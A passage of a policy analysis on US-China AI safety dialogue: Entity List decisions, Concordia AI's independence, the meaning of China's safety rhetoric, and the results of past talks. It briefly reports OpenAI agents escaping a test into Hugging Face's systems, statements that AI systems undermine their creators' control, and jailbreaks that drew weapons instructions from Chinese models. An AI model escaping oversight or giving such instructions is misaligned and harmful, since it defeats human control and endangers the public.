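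By then Zhipu was already under American restrictions. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) put the company and several of its subsidiaries on the Entity List, saying their AI research was helping to modernise China's armed forces. Zhipu objected that the decision had no factual basis. Eight months earlier, at the AI summit in Seoul, Zhipu had signed voluntary safety commitments alongside Western developers (DigiChina, *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*, 2025).

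The signature and the military work are compatible without any deception, though some people will see the signature as cover. The red lines that Zhang endorsed in Beijing did not restrict ordinary military uses of AI. A company can sincerely fear losing control of its systems and still sell them to an army, much as American developers with Pentagon contracts do.

### The Entity List decision on the Beijing Academy

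The Beijing Academy, or BAAI, had been even more prominent in the dialogues than Zhipu. Its founding chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, signed the first three IDAIS statements, and two of its other leaders signed at least one each. On 25 March 2025 the Commerce Department added BAAI to the Entity List. The department listed 80 bodies from China and elsewhere that day, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025).

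The department gave its reasons briefly in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025). Officials wrote that BAAI and a company called Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology had acquired or tried to acquire American goods "in support of China's military modernization", and that "these entities" had developed large AI models and advanced computing chips "for defense purposes". The wording covers both bodies together, so readers can't tell which of them did what. BAAI is known for its models, and the chips may have been the company's work. The rule lists both at addresses on the same floor of a Beijing building, which suggests a connection, but the officials did not describe one.

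They also did not name a military customer, a model or a date, and the legal standard does not require them to. The department may list a body if it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the body has acted against American security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of doing so. A committee from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. The department does not have to give notice or invite comments first.

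The decision is therefore serious evidence of an unusual kind. Officials with access to intelligence made a written claim about what BAAI had already done, rather than what it might do. But outsiders cannot check the facts behind it, and under the procedure a mistake is easier to make than to correct.

BAAI criticised the decision and asked the bureau to reverse it. It argued that AI is "a shared resource for humanity, akin to electricity", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese AI Academy Asks to Be Removed From Entity List* (2025). This does not answer the charge, because an institute can develop a technology for an army even if that technology is useful to everybody. BAAI would have answered better by saying who had paid for its models and who used them.

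Under the listing, officials by default refuse licences to send BAAI goods, software or technology, including some products made abroad. The listing does not forbid scientists to meet BAAI's staff or discuss published research with them, although The Wire China expected it to make international work on AI risks harder.

The department worried that BAAI might pass what it received from America to the Chinese army, but did not accuse it of trying to influence American policy. Any group that gave BAAI unpublished technical help after March 2025 would have to justify it. But even if the department's finding is entirely correct, a group that persuaded BAAI's leaders to oppose self-replicating AI in 2024 could have been doing exactly what it claimed. The decision strengthens the charge of naivety more than the charge of influence, and it strengthens the naivety charge only against people who had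 thought BAAI was a civilian body.

### Concordia AI

Concordia AI is the hardest case because, unlike the others, it claims to be independent. Its 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, describes it as a "certified social enterprise". Chinese national law has no separate legal form of that name. Such organisations usually register as ordinary companies, and a certifying body then confirms that they have a social purpose. The certificate is therefore some evidence of Concordia's aims, but little evidence of who funds its work or can give it instructions.

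The report discloses consulting fees but not the amounts or the companies that paid them, and it names no donors. Concordia added that the fees were unrelated to writing the report. Even if all of this is true, readers can't work out how much of Concordia's income depends on companies that the Chinese government regulates.

Concordia AI's work with state bodies is extensive and mostly public. In July 2025 it published a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI with the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. It also ran the biological and chemical tests for the laboratory's companion report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), according to the report's acknowledgements. Concordia AI says the heads of two state laboratories, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Gao Wen of Peng Cheng Lab in Shenzhen, spoke at its 2024 forum in Shanghai. Zhou returned for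 the 2026 forum, where Xue also spoke.

In November 2026 Concordia published a second framework, this time with Z.AI, on open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) present *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* as a companion to an updated version of the framework written with the Shanghai laboratory. Three of the eight named contributors work for Z.AI, so Concordia now writes safety guidance with a company on the Entity List. This is legal in China, but it may still deter American groups from working with Concordia, whatever they think of the guidance.

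The contents of this framework are a fairer test of independence than the names on its cover. Z.AI releases open-weight models, and some of the advice would be inconvenient for it. The framework recommends setting the capability levels that trigger precautions lower for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a developer cannot recall a model after publishing it. However, its list of risks from open release omits loss of control, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights makes this risk worse. The framework still includes loss of control among the red lines that no model should cross. A critic might call the omission convenient for Z.AI, but that complaint would be about a commercial interest and could be made about any safety guide that a company helps to write. If Z.AI has also paid Concordia for advice, readers ought to know that.

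Brian Tse, Concordia's founder, has said little in public about what independence means in practice. In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he called Concordia "an independent social enterprise" and, in the same answer, described its work on national standards and its advice to government bodies. When the host compared Concordia to FAR.AI in the United States, Tse agreed that the two had much in common but said that Concordia differed in being involved in national policy. He also said that technology and policy circles in Chinese cities are "quite intertwined", much more than Silicon Valley and Washington are. He evidently does not think that independence requires distance from the state. He seems to mean that Concordia chooses its own mission and funds itself, which would not satisfy an American critic.

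Tse himself has worked with both Chinese and Western organisations. According to GovAI's *Brian Tse*, he advises Shanghai's World AI Conference, sits on the safety committee of China's AI industry alliance, and is an AI expert for the think tank of the China Association for Science and Technology, an official body for scientists. He also did some work for BAAI before its listing, including on an early set of AI ethics principles. In the West, he is affiliated with GovAI in Britain and used to advise OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, an American-led coalition. His Western ties support the claim that Concordia is a channel for Western influence in China about as well as his Chinese ties support the claim that it is a channel for Chinese influence in the West.

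Concordia has escaped most of the public criticism, perhaps because it is less well known in Washington. The politicians and commentators who attacked the April panel concentrated on Xue and Zeng, and no prominent critic appears to have made a case against Concordia by name. The general arguments about Chinese law and party control still apply to it. Its best defence would be to publish its clients and donors, which it can do, and to disclose any requests from officials to change its work, though secrecy rules might prevent that.

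### Agents and experts

These ties are weak evidence of influence because they are common even among people who have no instructions from Beijing. China's leading universities and institutes are state bodies, and ministries choose their advisers from among the best-known scientists. DigiChina observed that some of the eight institutions in CnAISDA sit under ministries and that all are subject to state supervision. An American group could hardly find an eminent Chinese AI scientist without such a connection.

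Suppose, for illustration, that every agent of Beijing in this field holds an official post, and that 95 per cent of equally senior scientists who are not agents also hold one. Learning that a particular scientist holds a post should then raise a 10 per cent suspicion that the scientist is an agent to about 10.5 per cent. Now suppose that half of all agents send reports on their foreign contacts to a united front body, but only 5 per cent of the other scientists do. Finding such a report should raise the same 10 per cent suspicion to about 53 per cent. The real proportions are unknown, but critics have mostly collected evidence of the first kind.

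What the Chinese partners said at home, or before the dialogues with foreigners began, can also help show whether their concern is sincere. The committee that Xue chaired called for human control of AI in 2021, two years before the first IDAIS meeting, and Fu Ying led work on a similar principle in 2019. In July 2024 Andrew Yao told a conference in Shanghai that, with advanced AI, "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Singer and colleagues judged that the experts behind CnAISDA appear to be genuinely worried about catastrophe. This is plausible, because people who had invented the worry for Western visitors would have had little reason to press it at home. Sincere worry does not prove independence, however, and Yao was not defying the leadership, which had itself begun to talk about AI safety by 2024.

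The ties matter when choosing between a Chinese adviser and one from elsewhere. A senator who wants advice from somebody with nothing to lose in Beijing has a good reason to pass over Xue. That is also a reason to use his advice carefully, and it would apply even if he had never received an instruction.

People who favour dialogue also argue that official standing makes these partners worth meeting. A scientist with no access to ministers is easier to trust but much less useful for changing what Chinese laboratories do. Singer and colleagues thought a speech by Xi suggested that the experts behind CnAISDA might already be influencing the leadership's view of AI risk. The US government applies the same logic when it sends its own officials to meet Chinese officials.

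Critics answer that the same standing limits what a partner can say, and here their case is stronger. Listeners also struggle to separate a partner's professional opinion from his institution's interests. When the Asia Society visited Shanghai's AI conference in 2026, several Chinese contacts argued that American limits on computing power harm safety by leaving laboratories with fewer resources for testing. The goodwill gesture they requested most was removal from the Entity List, according to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. The argument about testing may well be true, but someone who only wanted the chips would have reason to make it too.

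How much these ties matter depends on the subject. A Tsinghua professor can speak fairly freely about AI systems that deceive their makers, because Beijing has no reason to want such systems and has said so. The same professor would take a personal risk by answering frankly about military AI, or about whether a particular Chinese company has kept its safety promises, so an American visitor can learn very little from a reassuring answer on those subjects.

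## Whether China's AI safety policy means what its defenders say

Beijing's standards and speeches are public and anyone can test many of China's AI models, so this evidence is easier to check than a professor's remarks in a private meeting. Several Western researchers have concluded from it that China increasingly shares their fears about advanced AI. In two 2025 articles, Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and official language, objected that they were reading too much into a shared vocabulary. His argument is the most careful form of the naivety charge, because he doesn't question anyone's loyalty and relies on policy texts and model tests instead of official posts.

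### The case for convergence

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, made the main case for the convergence view in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024). He argued that worry about catastrophic AI had spread from China's leading scientists towards its leaders. In 2021 Gao Wen of Peng Cheng Lab co-wrote a paper on AI that improves itself until it far surpasses people. The paper warned that without countermeasures the result would "inevitably be catastrophic". Gao was well placed to spread the idea because he was the only scientist who had led a Politburo study session on AI. In October 2023 Xi Jinping's proposal for governing AI worldwide repeated the call for human control that Xue Lan's committee had made two years earlier.

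Sheehan's most important document was the decision of the Third Plenum, a meeting in July 2024 at which the party leadership set out its economic and social policy. The leaders called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". This clause follows food safety, drug safety and biosecurity in a passage on threats to the public, and the leaders dealt with AI-generated content in another section, so Sheehan was confident that they did not mean censorship. He was less sure what they did mean. An article in the party newspaper People's Daily called for research into "frontier safety technology", but the official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms, not the extreme risks that worry Western safety researchers.

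In December 2024, 17 Chinese developers signed a safety pledge that an industry alliance had drafted. Scott Singer, also at Carnegie, and his co-writers Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest noted in AI Frontiers that the pledge closely mirrored the promises developers from around the world had made in Seoul that year. Elsewhere, in a passage that Colville quotes, Singer described "a surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading developers in both countries.

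Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw something similar in the tests that the Shanghai AI Laboratory published in July 2025. The lab's researchers studied much the same risks as American and British testers, with similar methods, and used software from Britain's AI Security Institute. Colville also quotes Clark as writing that "China cares about the same safety risks as us".

Concordia AI, Brian Tse's organisation, collects much of the evidence for this view. Its database shows Chinese research on the safety of advanced AI growing from a couple of papers a month in 2023 to 50 or 60 by mid-2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, the notes to a podcast episode about a trip there. Sheehan observed in 2024 that most such work came from universities and that China's leading AI companies published relatively little. The number of papers is therefore better evidence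 about Chinese scientists than about the companies that build the models.

An article in the journal Nature in late 2025 went much further than Sheehan. By Colville's account, it argued that China was leading the world in AI governance and that other governments "should get on board" with the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Beijing had proposed that July. Sheehan had claimed only that Chinese leaders were becoming more worried, so refuting the article would not refute him. He thought those leaders were at least as worried about falling behind the United States, and he called a binding international agreement on advanced AI "a long shot".

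### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security. A policy on AI *anquan* may be meant to keep a model under its developers' control, protect it from hackers, or stop it from discussing the Tiananmen Square massacre. Sheehan warned readers about this in 2024 and wrote "safety/security" wherever he could not tell which was meant. He also noted that China's first AI regulations required *anquan* evaluations to prevent the spread of politically sensitive or otherwise unlawful content.

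Colville looked at what a company has to do to satisfy the regulator. In March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, released standards for generative AI that were to take effect that November. They tell developers how to filter and label training data, and list 31 main risks to guard against. Violations of "core socialist values", the party's official national virtues, are at the top of the list. These include undermining national unity, endangering national security, and promoting terrorism and extremism. Colville acknowledged that some of the other risks match those in foreign standards.

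Developers must also build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, covering every language and type of content their service offers, and update it at least once a month. One set of sample questions, marketed as a supplement to the standard, gives an idea of what the regulator wants. A body with a key role in drafting the standard helped to write the questions. They check for things an American company would not call safety, namely whether a model recognises that advocating human rights can threaten state power, that Taiwan's democratisation undermines national unity, and that academic research or public art can be a form of extremism.

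Ten of the 17 companies that signed the December pledge had contributed to the standards. Two scientists who had written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan had also contributed. Colville inferred that the standards are probably a fair guide to what the signatories meant by "AI safety and security" in the pledge.

This argument goes a little too far. Large companies help draft technical standards in most countries, and a firm that works on a censorship rule can still mean something else by a promise about catastrophic risk. Singer's comparison with the Seoul commitments is better evidence of what the pledge covers, because it is based on the pledge itself.

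The overlap does show that the same companies work under both meanings of *anquan*, but only the political one is legally binding. Developers must satisfy the Cyberspace Administration before launching a service in China, whereas the pledge is voluntary. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026), the human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang similarly argued that ideological control and regime security are central to what Beijing calls AI safety, and that American negotiators should remember this. She also thought some cooperation on catastrophic risks was necessary.

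### What the model tests show

Colville then questioned three Chinese models: DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Z.AI's GLM-4.5. He asked them in English to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. DeepSeek and GLM described the government's efforts to protect minority cultures and named no programmes. Qwen named some, but also praised the official ones. When he asked a question from the sample set about Taiwan's democratisation, GLM answered that there was no such thing.

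Colville's test had only two questions, and he did not say how often he repeated them. There is still little doubt about the result, because Wang refers to testing of major Chinese models that found systematic limits on what they say about Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Taiwan and Xi.

His second article, after the one in Nature, is about dangerous information. Colville and his colleagues at the China Media Project took about five minutes to get DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to explain how to make illegal drugs, explosives, and biological and chemical weapons, using an old and simple trick. OpenAI, by contrast, closed their accounts after a single attempt. Colville asked why a country so devoted to regulating AI should be worse at preventing this than one with hardly any rules.

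The article gives no protocol for these tests, so readers can't tell how many prompts the testers tried, how many failed, or who judged that the instructions were accurate. The comparison includes only one American company. Colville also cited DeepSeek's own technical papers, which reported that its model failed under such tricks up to three times as often as comparable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba. This evidence is sounder because DeepSeek had no reason to exaggerate its own failure rate. But since Alibaba is also Chinese, the figure is better evidence about DeepSeek than about China.

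People who favour cooperation have since confirmed the general finding. The Cognitive Revolution's host, who went to China in July 2026 to test the belief that Beijing does not care about AI safety, began by conceding that Chinese safeguards were weaker than the best American ones. He cited Concordia AI's monitoring of 47 models and work by Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, who sits on the Safe AI Forum's board. Gleave found OpenAI's and Anthropic's models the hardest to trick, Google's and xAI's easier, and the Chinese models easier still. Concordia's results pointed the same way, though the opposite result would have suited both Gleave and Concordia better.

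The host added that leaving out OpenAI and Anthropic would remove most of the gap between the two countries. The remark flatters Anthropic, which sponsored the episode, so it needs some caution, but it fits the order that Gleave found. If the host is right, Colville's comparison with OpenAI made China look further behind the typical American developer than it is.

It is harder to infer Beijing's priorities from weak safeguards. As Colville noted, the American government hardly regulates AI, so OpenAI's strong safeguards must be mainly OpenAI's doing and do not show that Washington worries about bioweapons. By the same reasoning, DeepSeek's failures are weak evidence that Beijing does not worry about them. They are better evidence of what the regulator enforces, since it demands thousands of test questions, puts politics first, and still approves services that give dangerous answers when users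 try a well-known trick. However, the comparison between political and weapons questions is uneven, because Colville asked the political ones plainly, disguised the ones about weapons, and did not report whether the disguise would also have defeated the political filters.

### Motives in the policy texts

Colville's second article also set out what Chinese officials have said they want from AI. The government's 2017 AI plan listed a stronger international position as the main benefit, ahead of security and economic growth. In 2018 Xi called AI a "strategic lever" in the global technology race. In 2025 the Cyberspace Administration published a safety framework that used many phrases familiar to Western safety researchers. An official commentary said the framework would "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and so help Chinese AI expand abroad.

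The commentary is the best evidence in either article because it openly states a commercial and diplomatic motive. Anyone who presented the framework as pure concern for humanity would have to reconsider. But a commercial motive doesn't make the concern false. Aircraft makers advertise their safety records to sell aircraft, and they still have good reason to prevent crashes.

Colville predicted that safety would lose whenever it conflicted with growth. One of his examples was a Chinese company whose test vehicle ran over two pedestrians in Hunan after the company had announced plans for 70,000 self-driving cars. A single accident proves little, and American test cars have hit people too. His point about open models was stronger. Chinese developers release their best systems as open-weight models, despite warnings from scientists such as Yoshua Bengio that criminals can use them too. Xi promised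 in November 2025 to deepen open-source cooperation with other countries, and Colville concluded that China could no longer reverse course.

Beijing has moved more than he expected, though it has not reversed the policy. By October 2026 China had introduced export controls on AI, though Concordia AI did not expect them to end the release of open models. Z.AI had also released a new model, GLM-5.3, in stages. The motive for such restrictions is uncertain. When the controls were still a rumour, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* that she could not tell whether Beijing feared unsafe models or leaks of Chinese know-how.

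Colville was sceptical of WAICO, which he expected to spread Chinese products and Chinese ideas about governance. He mentioned Concordia in passing as a well-connected group that amplifies Beijing's promises. But he also wrote that some Chinese scientists seem sincere, that international cooperation "is a must", and that China has to be included, though he objected to the idea that it should lead.

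### Xi's speech of July 2026

Both of Colville's articles came before the clearest official statements on the subject. For years Xi had mentioned AI's risks mostly alongside its promise. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, he stressed superiority and self-reliance in AI but also called for new laws and risk monitoring, according to a state media summary translated by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). His tone became more worried in 2026. On 8 July he told the country's scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword", and Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) summed up the change as a move from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong".

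On 17 July Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which he had never attended in person. He asked how people should live with "thinking machines" and repeated that AI must always remain under human control. He also called on governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Arcesati called this Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a danger specific to AI.

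In *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, Sheehan (2026) thought the speech's language striking and expected it to help Chinese researchers and officials who work on the problem, because they can quote Xi in funding applications and disputes between ministries. But he warned that officials also say "loss of control" about industrial systems that go wrong, and that "controllable" used to mean controllable by the state. He also told safety researchers not to read too much into Xi's call for emergency response systems. China's first technical document on emergency response for generative AI dealt mostly with harmful content. Sheehan's warnings repeat Colville's argument about *anquan*, although he is the leading advocate of the convergence view.

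Other specialists disagreed about the motive. Arcesati found it unclear whether the leaders fear AI with aims of its own, as Western safety researchers do, or something broader, such as people surrendering their judgement to machines. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a risk consultancy, saw a "meaningful posture shift", which she attributed to China's progress. She argued that officials had treated the safety of the most powerful models as a distant matter while Chinese models lagged behind, but that to lead abroad, they now have to address other countries' worries. She left open whether the shift was strategic or opportunistic.

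The speech also shows what Xi was ready to commit to. He offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and said China would give 30 countries access to an AI weather-warning system. But he gave no figures or deadlines for preventing loss of control, and named no institution to work on it.

A week later, a commentary on the website of Qiushi, the party's main theoretical journal, applied the theme to a real incident. Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?"), discussed the OpenAI models that had broken out of a test that month and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Zhong treated the danger as real, reporting that more and more people no longer see loss of control as science fiction. Zhong also used the incident to criticise the United States, blaming its market-led approach,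 and argued that the right response was to govern AI faster, not to refuse to develop it.

Beijing was less receptive to American warnings about AI. In September 2026, after prominent people at American AI companies warned of human extinction and called for slower development, China dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering". In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026) wrote that Beijing saw the calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. In The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), she wrote that Beijing's more immediate fear was people using AI to tear society apart.

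Yet a third version of the national safety framework, released the same month, warned that AI may show a self-accelerating trend, Thorbecke reported. That is close to the self-improvement Gao wrote about in 2021. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the dangers the Americans described. Officials in Beijing can evidently take a risk seriously and still suspect the motives of foreigners who talk about it.

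### The Qiushi essay of November 2026

Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) gave the plainest warning so far in Qiushi's issue of 16 November. The essay, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and could even threaten human survival. Eleven days later the journal's website repeated the passage in a digest, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?") (求是网, 2026), so its editors were evidently comfortable with it.

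*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in so authoritative an outlet. It also cautions that some people may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the essay does not call for slowing down. The meaning of the key term is also uncertain, because some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress.

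The rest of the essay supports the sceptics more than that one word does, because its priorities are strange for somebody who believes that humanity may be in danger. The warning about survival takes up a single sentence, after passages on faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan then complains about unnamed countries that impose export controls and form exclusive clubs, plainly meaning the United States. The essay recommends that countries begin with low-sensitivity subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

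In the essay, Qing Yuan argues that rival blocs cannot agree on everything soon and should first build trust through easier projects. Qing Yuan also calls for red lines that apply to everyone, and regrets that distrust has delayed joint risk assessment and controls on military AI. A Western diplomat might give similar advice. But if an intelligence explosion is a real possibility, trust built on weather forecasts may come too late, and an author who took the timing seriously would have had to address that.

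### Broken promises and a stagnating risk

In The Cognitive Revolution's episode, the host gave a substantial answer to arguments like Colville's, though he was addressing American sceptics in general. He argued that the Chinese government regulates AI far more than the American one does. Companies talk to the Cyberspace Administration every week and sometimes every day. In 2023, he said, the government made companies with models like ChatGPT wait about six months to launch them while officials wrote the rules. This refutes the claim that China would never slow its own industry. However, the rules that followed are the ones that put core socialist values first, so the delay shows that Beijing will hold back its industry for political control, but not that it would do as much to prevent a catastrophe.

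The host also made a distinction that Colville had not discussed: Chinese rules apply to the service a company offers, not to the underlying model. Officials assume that few people can run a very large model themselves, and they believe they could force cloud companies inside China to remove a dangerous one. He thought they might be right about China, but the government has no such power elsewhere. On his account, the government has a plan to protect its own public from a dangerous open model but has given too little thought to people in other countries, including those who might use the model to make a pathogen that then spreads to China.

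The companies' promises are another weak point for the convergence view. Singer and his co-authors wrote in AI Frontiers in October 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though compliance was patchy everywhere. They also wrote that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of the Chinese pledge. A comment below the article disputes this, saying that the second round was only a plan for future work, which companies had not yet had a chance to sign, and that DeepSeek and others had reported in July 2025 on how they were carrying out the first. Such a report would be better evidence than a signature, provided outsiders could check it.

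In July 2026 The Cognitive Revolution's host still considered the Seoul promises a real failure. His best guess was that Chinese companies see setting standards as the government's job and feel that publishing their own would be overstepping. This is plausible, but it weakens the argument of anyone who had presented the signatures as evidence of intent. If the companies were waiting for the state to write the rules, their promises were weak evidence of what they would do.

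Concordia AI, whose 2026 *State of AI Safety in China* covers the year to June, also monitors models from several countries. It compares each model's capabilities with its safety in cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its measures of risk had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed an important threshold. These trends don't describe Chinese models alone. Still, Colville had tested for misuse, where safety was improving, and progress had stalled on loss of control, the risk that the convergence view is mainly about.

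Official opinion in China has not been uniform either. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI could escape control, but gave this a medium-to-low priority because it thought it unlikely to happen soon. In September 2026 Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to both loss of control and the use of AI in biology.

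### Which part of the charge survives

Colville's claim about priorities holds up well, and the people he criticised mostly agree with it. Political control comes first in the rules that companies have to obey, and Beijing has delayed its own industry to enforce it. Growth comes next. Party advisers often repeat that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", a line Sheehan quoted in 2024. Singer and his co-authors concluded in 2025 that the safety of the most advanced AI was "a secondary priority" in China.

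The harsher claim, that Beijing does not care about catastrophic risk at all, is much weaker. China's scientists were worried before the dialogues began, the leadership has adopted their language, and Qiushi, a leading party journal, has warned that AI might threaten human survival. Some of this is surely meant to impress foreigners, but Qiushi is an unlikely place to do that, since its main readers are party officials, who may act on the warning.

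The Chinese government's obsession with control also gives it a selfish reason to fear an AI that nobody controls. Tegmark relied on the same kind of self-interest when he argued on Capitol Hill that cooperation does not require trust.

There is still little evidence of China giving up economic or strategic advantages for AI safety. Beijing held back chatbots in 2023 while it wrote rules about what they could say, but there is no comparable case of it delaying a leading model because the model might help to make a weapon or escape control. The staged release of GLM-5.3 could be an early sign of more caution, as could the export controls if their purpose turns out to be safety. Until there is a clear case, anyone who tells Washington that China will accept limits on its AI that require such sacrifices is making a prediction that the speeches alone are not enough to support.

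The naivety charge therefore fits some people better than others. It has little force against Sheehan, who explained the ambiguity of *anquan* a year before Colville did and warned that both governments had good reason to distrust each other. Clark's sentence is easier to attack, because "the same safety risks" leaves out the political ones that Chinese companies must deal with first. The Nature article is the most open to the charge, because it cited China's regulations as grounds for governments to join an organisation, and much of that regulation exists to control what people can read.

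Colville regards AI that helps an authoritarian government shape public opinion as a catastrophic risk in its own right, so he thinks a joint declaration on "AI safety" could make things worse by lending respectability to censorship. Groups that favour cooperation can avoid much of this problem by naming the specific danger they mean. The 2024 IDAIS red lines against AI that copies itself or deceives its makers are fairly safe, because a term like "self-replication" would be very hard to apply to political speech, such as speech about Taiwan.

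## What past talks with China produced

Critics who call dialogue with China naive usually say that Beijing uses it to gain time, status or relief from American controls on advanced chips. The talks held since 2023 offer a way to test this. If Beijing had gained time or relief, Washington would have postponed or loosened a restriction. Gains in status are harder to measure, although Chinese state media tend to advertise them.

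### Geneva and the nuclear statement

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to begin official talks on AI, according to a Fudan University account. Their officials met in Geneva the following May. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Even Singer, who favours talks and so belongs to the side that critics call naive, concluded that the meeting "failed to deliver meaningful progress".

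The delegations probably differed less than his summary suggests. Tarun Chhabra, a White House adviser, and Seth Center, a State Department official, led the American team, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that China's science and industry ministries, economic planning agency and internet regulator took part in a supporting role. The governments differed more in what they wanted. According to Geopolitechs, Beijing treated the talks as one pillar of a steadier relationship, rather like earlier talks on climate, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

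The critics are right that China came to Geneva looking for relief from chip export controls, but it got none. Eight months later, the same American administration put Zhipu, whose chief executive had signed the scientists' red lines in Beijing, on the Entity List. The Geneva talks give good reason to expect China to bring up export controls whenever AI safety is on the agenda, but they are weak evidence that the United States makes concessions in exchange for dialogue.

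In November 2024 Biden and Xi declared that people, not AI, should decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that this was not a formal agreement and that neither country made its restraint depend on the other's. The governments negotiated when and where to announce the policy, but each would presumably have followed it anyway, and nobody can check whether either does. However, Xi made the statement without being given chips for it, so Beijing does not always demand something in return for a promise about AI.

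Official talks then lapsed. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two countries had gone more than two years without an official conversation on the subject. Xiao is deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that Fu Ying heads.

### What the scientists' meetings changed

Unofficial talks continued in the meantime. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) counted a dozen between Chinese and Western groups since 2023, including some that officials attended in a private capacity. Other talks began earlier, and in Hass and Edelman's *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman drew on seven years in a Track II dialogue about AI and national security.

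The IDAIS meetings left the fullest public record. The scientists began near Oxford with a general call for coordinated research and governance, then proposed prohibitions in Beijing. In Venice they called AI safety a "global public good", meaning that states should cooperate on it despite their rivalry. They had earlier described a future danger, but in Shanghai in 2025 they wrote that some existing systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They asked for systems that are safe by design rather than made safe by later repairs.

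IDAIS lists 20 signatories for the first meeting, 25 for Beijing and 33 for Venice. Most are academics, and hardly any work for the companies whose conduct the statements were meant to change. The Beijing list includes leaders from Zhipu, ByteDance and a smaller Chinese company, RealAI. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic who signed in Venice, is the only signatory on the three lists from a leading American developer. Nobody signed for OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek or Alibaba. The near absence of leading American developers weakens the criticism that such meetings constrain the United States.

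Any effect on policy is difficult to trace. The Chinese leadership called for oversight of AI safety in July 2024, four months after officials in Beijing had welcomed the red lines. But Chinese scientists and the government's own expert committee had been saying similar things since 2021, so the timing alone doesn't show that the dialogue added anything. In Washington, the most likely effect is a channel for reporting AI incidents, which the two governments agreed to create in 2026. It resembles the emergency agreements that the scientists had proposed in Venice, but it also resembles the Cold War hotline, so officials could have thought of it without the scientists' proposal.

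Companies have moved very little towards what the statements called for. The Shanghai participants wanted mandatory safety evaluations, yet only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published evaluation results alongside any release in the past year, according to Concordia AI figures that Thorbecke cites. American developers have hardly respected the red lines either. The scientists wanted to prohibit systems that improve themselves autonomously, but in September 2026 progress in this ability was causing alarm, and OpenAI's chief scientist was calling for voluntary slowdowns. The Beijing statement had also called for a ban on systems that enable cyberattacks, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

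The dialogues have not proved able to restrain anyone. This counts against any organiser who promised quick results. It also weakens the critics' case that the meetings are dangerous, because the statements did not slow American companies, even if they were meant to do so while Chinese companies pressed ahead.

Xiao offers another explanation for the meagre results, writing that the main obstacles are political and that experts at IDAIS and in other Track II talks are already discussing many of the technical questions. This is plausible, but Xiao's centre could be expected to take this view because its head has signed three of the statements.

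### Topics on which the two countries already agree

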